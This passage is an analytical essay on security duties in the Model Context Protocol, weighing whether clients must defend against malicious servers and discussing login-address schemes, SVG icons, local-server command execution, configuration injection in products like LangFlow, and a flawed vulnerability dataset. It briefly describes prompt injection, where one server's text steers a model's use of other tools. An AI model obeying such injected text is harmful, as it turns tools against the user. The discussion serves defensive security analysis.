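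The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that trusting a server means accepting whatever it does. A user who connects a remote weather server agrees that it may learn which cities they ask about, and may rely on its forecasts, but doesn't give it permission to run programs on their laptop. Signing in doesn't grant that permission either, because the access token lets the client use the server and gives the server no rights over the client's machine.

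A local server is different, because the client starts it as a program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the official SDKs don't defend a client against one. Reports that a local server can crash or stall its client are out of scope unless a remote server can also reach the faulty code or the flaw lets a program escape a sandbox. This seems like the right limit, but the policy covers only the specification and the official SDKs, so it doesn't bind OpenCode.

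### How far the browser comparison goes

People also choose which web pages to visit, and far more casually than they choose MCP servers. Browser makers still treat it as a serious browser flaw if a page can start a program on the visitor's computer. The visitor's choice of site doesn't excuse the flaw, because much of a browser's purpose is to let people visit sites they have no reason to trust.

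arjunkmrm (2025), a GitHub user, proposed that MCP's TypeScript SDK refuse login addresses with dangerous schemes. Another user, paoloricciuti, objected that a server could still supply an ordinary `https:` address that leads to a page with hostile JavaScript. arjunkmrm answered that this risk was relatively contained, because the page would have a different origin from the client, whereas a `javascript:` address runs inside the client's own origin. A client that opens the login page properly therefore gets the browser's protection. The client in the OpenCode attack lost that protection by passing the address to a shell first.

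The comparison fits login addresses, icons and error messages well, because in each case the client displays or opens something a stranger supplied. Developers have known how to do that safely for decades.

It fails in at least two other cases, one of which is the local server. A local MCP server is a downloaded program, and few people blame the browser for what a downloaded program does when somebody runs it. A client can show the command and ask before running it, but it can't ensure that the program isn't malicious.

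The other is prompt injection. A browser stops one site's script from reading another site's data, but nothing stops one server's text from influencing how a model uses other servers' tools. No change to the client's code makes a model reliably ignore hostile text, so it would be unreasonable to call every successful injection a flaw in the client. But the client can reasonably be expected to limit what a misled model can do, for instance by asking the user before it runs a command or starts a new server.

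### What the specification asks of clients

The protocol's maintainers have partly answered this question in their security guidance, which describes how malicious MCP servers can use login addresses to run code on the client's machine and how clients can prevent it. The guidance for the November 2025 revision already banned opening those addresses through a shell, long before the OpenCode reply.

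The specification uses "must" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for an option. The table lists the main duties under the July 2026 revision and its security guidance.

| What the client handles | Must | Should | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login addresses | Accept only web schemes; never open them through a shell | Check against a list of allowed schemes | |
| Icons | Take precautions against compromise; reject `javascript:` and `file:` addresses | Support SVG | Clean icon files or refuse some types |
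| Schemas for tools | Not fetch references to other network addresses automatically | Limit the schema's size or checking time | Offer such fetching as a setting, off by default |
| Tool calls | | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations; show the inputs | |
| Tool results | | Check them before the model reads them | |
| Local servers added with one click | Show the exact command in full and get approval | Run the server in a sandbox | |

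The specification explains the size limits in the row for schemas as a defence against a malicious schema, and schemas come from servers. Model Context Protocol also requires clients to guard against an attacker who controls one of the login services they use. These rules would have little point if connecting to a server meant that the client could trust it.

The rules are weaker where the model is involved. For tool results, Model Context Protocol requires servers to sanitise their output but only recommends that clients check it. A malicious server will ignore the requirement, so protection against an attacker depends entirely on clients following the recommendation. The July revision didn't change this. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists new rules for sessions, sign-in and schemas, but none that requires a client to escape a server's text before displaying it. Akamai credits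 the revision with removing several older risks, including session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers.

The ban on shells is in the guidance, a separate tutorial, and not in the specification's page of security considerations for sign-in. That page links to the tutorial, but only in discussing other attacks. A developer could read the specification's sign-in pages carefully, build everything they require, and never come across the rule.

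Even developers who repaired this flaw don't always follow the guidance. On Windows, the repaired OpenCode still passes the address to PowerShell, now with correct quoting, which works but is forbidden by the guidance. Anomaly can decide for itself whether to comply, because the MCP project's security policy covers reports about the specification and the official SDKs, not about other companies' clients.

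Anthropic defended keeping icon sanitising optional after Belt reported that script in an SVG icon could run in a client. It closed the report as "Informative", a category for reports that need no fix. According to Belt, Anthropic argued that compulsory sanitising would be needlessly restrictive for clients that work only in trusted environments, and that the choice should be left to each client's developers. It cited Cursor, which had blocked the icons, as evidence that this arrangement worked.

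The reply has some merit, because a client that loads icons through an `<img>` element is safe without sanitising anything. Requiring one technique would burden clients that already solve the problem another way. But the rule could instead require that script in an icon never run. This would barely affect trusted environments, since icons don't need script. The July wording comes close, with its general duty to take "appropriate security precautions", but it leaves developers to work out which ones are appropriate.

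Anthropic has taken the opposite position when the flaw was in its own software. It paid Veria Labs for reporting the sign-in flaws in Claude Code and MCP Inspector, and an official advisory and a CVE followed for MCP Inspector. Cloudflare and Google also fixed flaws that only a malicious server could exploit. The vendors differ in what they say about trust, but most of them change the client.

### What a block in the SDK can do

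arjunkmrm's proposal of August 2025 began as a strict rule under which the SDK would accept only `http:` and `https:` for every sign-in address. paoloricciuti wondered whether some login service might need a scheme of its own, as the application Raycast does with the `raycast://` links that open it. arjunkmrm then narrowed the proposal to refusing `javascript:` in the login address. A maintainer, pcarleton, wanted the SDK to reject bad metadata as it arrived, so that nobody had to remember the check at each place that used the address, and moved the work to another proposed change.

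The result was a block on dangerous URL schemes, the fix that Veria Labs rated above every other. Client developers get it with an update, even if they don't know about the attack. But the block is weaker than the guidance, which permits only web schemes.

An SDK can't do much about the other half of the problem, because it returns a valid address and the client decides how to open it. Even the strict version of the block would not have stopped the attack on Claude Code. Developers also have to ship the new version before it protects users, so Veria Labs' claim that the protection spread "instantly" needs qualifying. OpenCode's long delay in updating `open` shows that developers may not ship updates promptly.

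### When the input is configuration

In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official SDKs, including those for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, will run any command in a local server's configuration. These four SDKs have more than 150 million combined downloads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security's summary of the reply, Anthropic considers the design a secure default and says that developers are responsible for sanitising the input.

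This dispute resembles the others, except that a configuration entry for a local server is meant to tell the client which command to run, so there is nothing to escape. A login address, by contrast, arrives in a server response, and no client ever needs to run any part of it.

It matters who can write the configuration entry. In most of the cases that OX Security lists, a stranger using a web application can write it, rather than the user or a malicious server. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, lets visitors obtain an access token without logging in and then add a "server" whose command runs on the machine that hosts LangFlow. TechTalks reports that researchers found more than 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet. In DocsGPT and LettaAI, the settings page offered only remote servers, but an attacker could edit the request to specify a local one. Among the exceptions,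 Windsurf comes closest to a hostile server response, because the attacker's text reached the configuration through the model.

Anthropic's argument is strong on the narrow question of whether the SDK can filter commands. The SDK can refuse a `javascript:` login address because no legitimate login service needs one, but it can't refuse all commands, because every local server needs one, and it can't tell good commands from bad ones. OX Security's own research illustrates the difficulty. Upsonic and Flowise allowed only a few named programs, but the researchers got round the restriction by putting their command in the arguments of a permitted program. The fault in LangFlow is that strangers can reach the settings, and only LangFlow's developers can change that. The developers of LiteLLM, another product on the list, did fix their code.

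The number of products with the same mistake favors OX Security's side. Its researchers found it in more than a dozen, built by developers who presumably had not copied it from one another, and a tool that so many people misuse in the same way may be badly designed. A safer SDK might refuse to start a command until the application confirms that the user approved it. Careless developers could make their applications confirm automatically, so it's hard to say how many of these flaws such a step would have prevented. The guidance already requires clients to show the command and ask for approval, but only for servers that a user adds with one click. It has no equivalent requirement for web applications that accept configurations from many people.

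Other developers also rejected OX Security's reports, including those of LangChain's MCP adapters, FastMCP, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Some replied that their product exists to let users run code, some that they only supply the transport, and some that the code runs in a sandbox. OX Security concedes that a sandbox protects other users' data, but notes that an attacker can still use the machine's computing power for free, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

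A case in Claude Code falls between the two kinds of dispute. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes how a malicious pull request, a change that an outsider proposes to a project, can run code through the project's settings when a developer switches to that branch. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project, but doesn't ask again when the content changes. Immersive Labs quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, that protecting an already trusted project against a later malicious change is outside the prompt's threat model. This is the same argument as in the OpenCode case, but it is harder to dismiss here because the input is configuration and the user did approve the project. However, the user had not decided to trust the person who wrote the change, and a developer may well switch to a branch to find out whether it is safe.

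### Whether the protocol is at fault

He and colleagues blame the protocol more broadly. They argue that MCP software has so many well-known kinds of flaw because of missing security requirements in the specification "rather than isolated developer error". Their dataset is the best available test of that claim, and it appears to be evidence against it.

| Cause, as the researchers labelled it | Flaws (of 24) |
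|---|---|
| Weak validation of input | 18 |
| Weak control of access | 4 |
| Gap in the protocol | 3 |

Some flaws have more than one label, and one has none. Three are labeled protocol gaps, two in SDKs and one in a server. Each lets a web page reach a local server or lets a crafted string tie up the processor. None of the eight flaws in clients is labeled a protocol gap.

The labels can't settle the matter, however, because they record the flaw in the code and not why the developer wrote it that way. If a specification never mentions escaping, the resulting flaw will look like weak validation. To support their claim, the researchers would need to show that clearer rules lead to fewer flaws, or that MCP software is worse than comparable software, and they note that nobody has made that comparison. OpenCode is a small piece of evidence against their claim, because the flaw stayed in the product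 even though the guidance included a rule against shells.

The dataset also contains little information about malicious servers in particular. At least four of the eight client flaws involve no server response. Two are in the code generator Orval, one is the Dive link, and one comes from LibreChat's handling of server configurations.

The paper's biggest weakness is that its sample omits known client flaws. He and colleagues started from 119 records that a keyword search returned, and report that their filtering kept every high-severity MCP case known from public advisories. But CVE-2025-6514, the critical flaw in mcp-remote, is missing, although the paper's bibliography includes JFrog's article about it. The sign-in flaws in Cherry Studio, Cursor, openmcp-client and MCP Inspector are missing too. Adding those five would give 13 flaws in clients and 11 in servers, instead of 8 and 11. The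 true proportions are unknown, since the search probably missed server flaws as well, but because five additions reverse the ranking, the sample can't show whether clients or servers are less safe.
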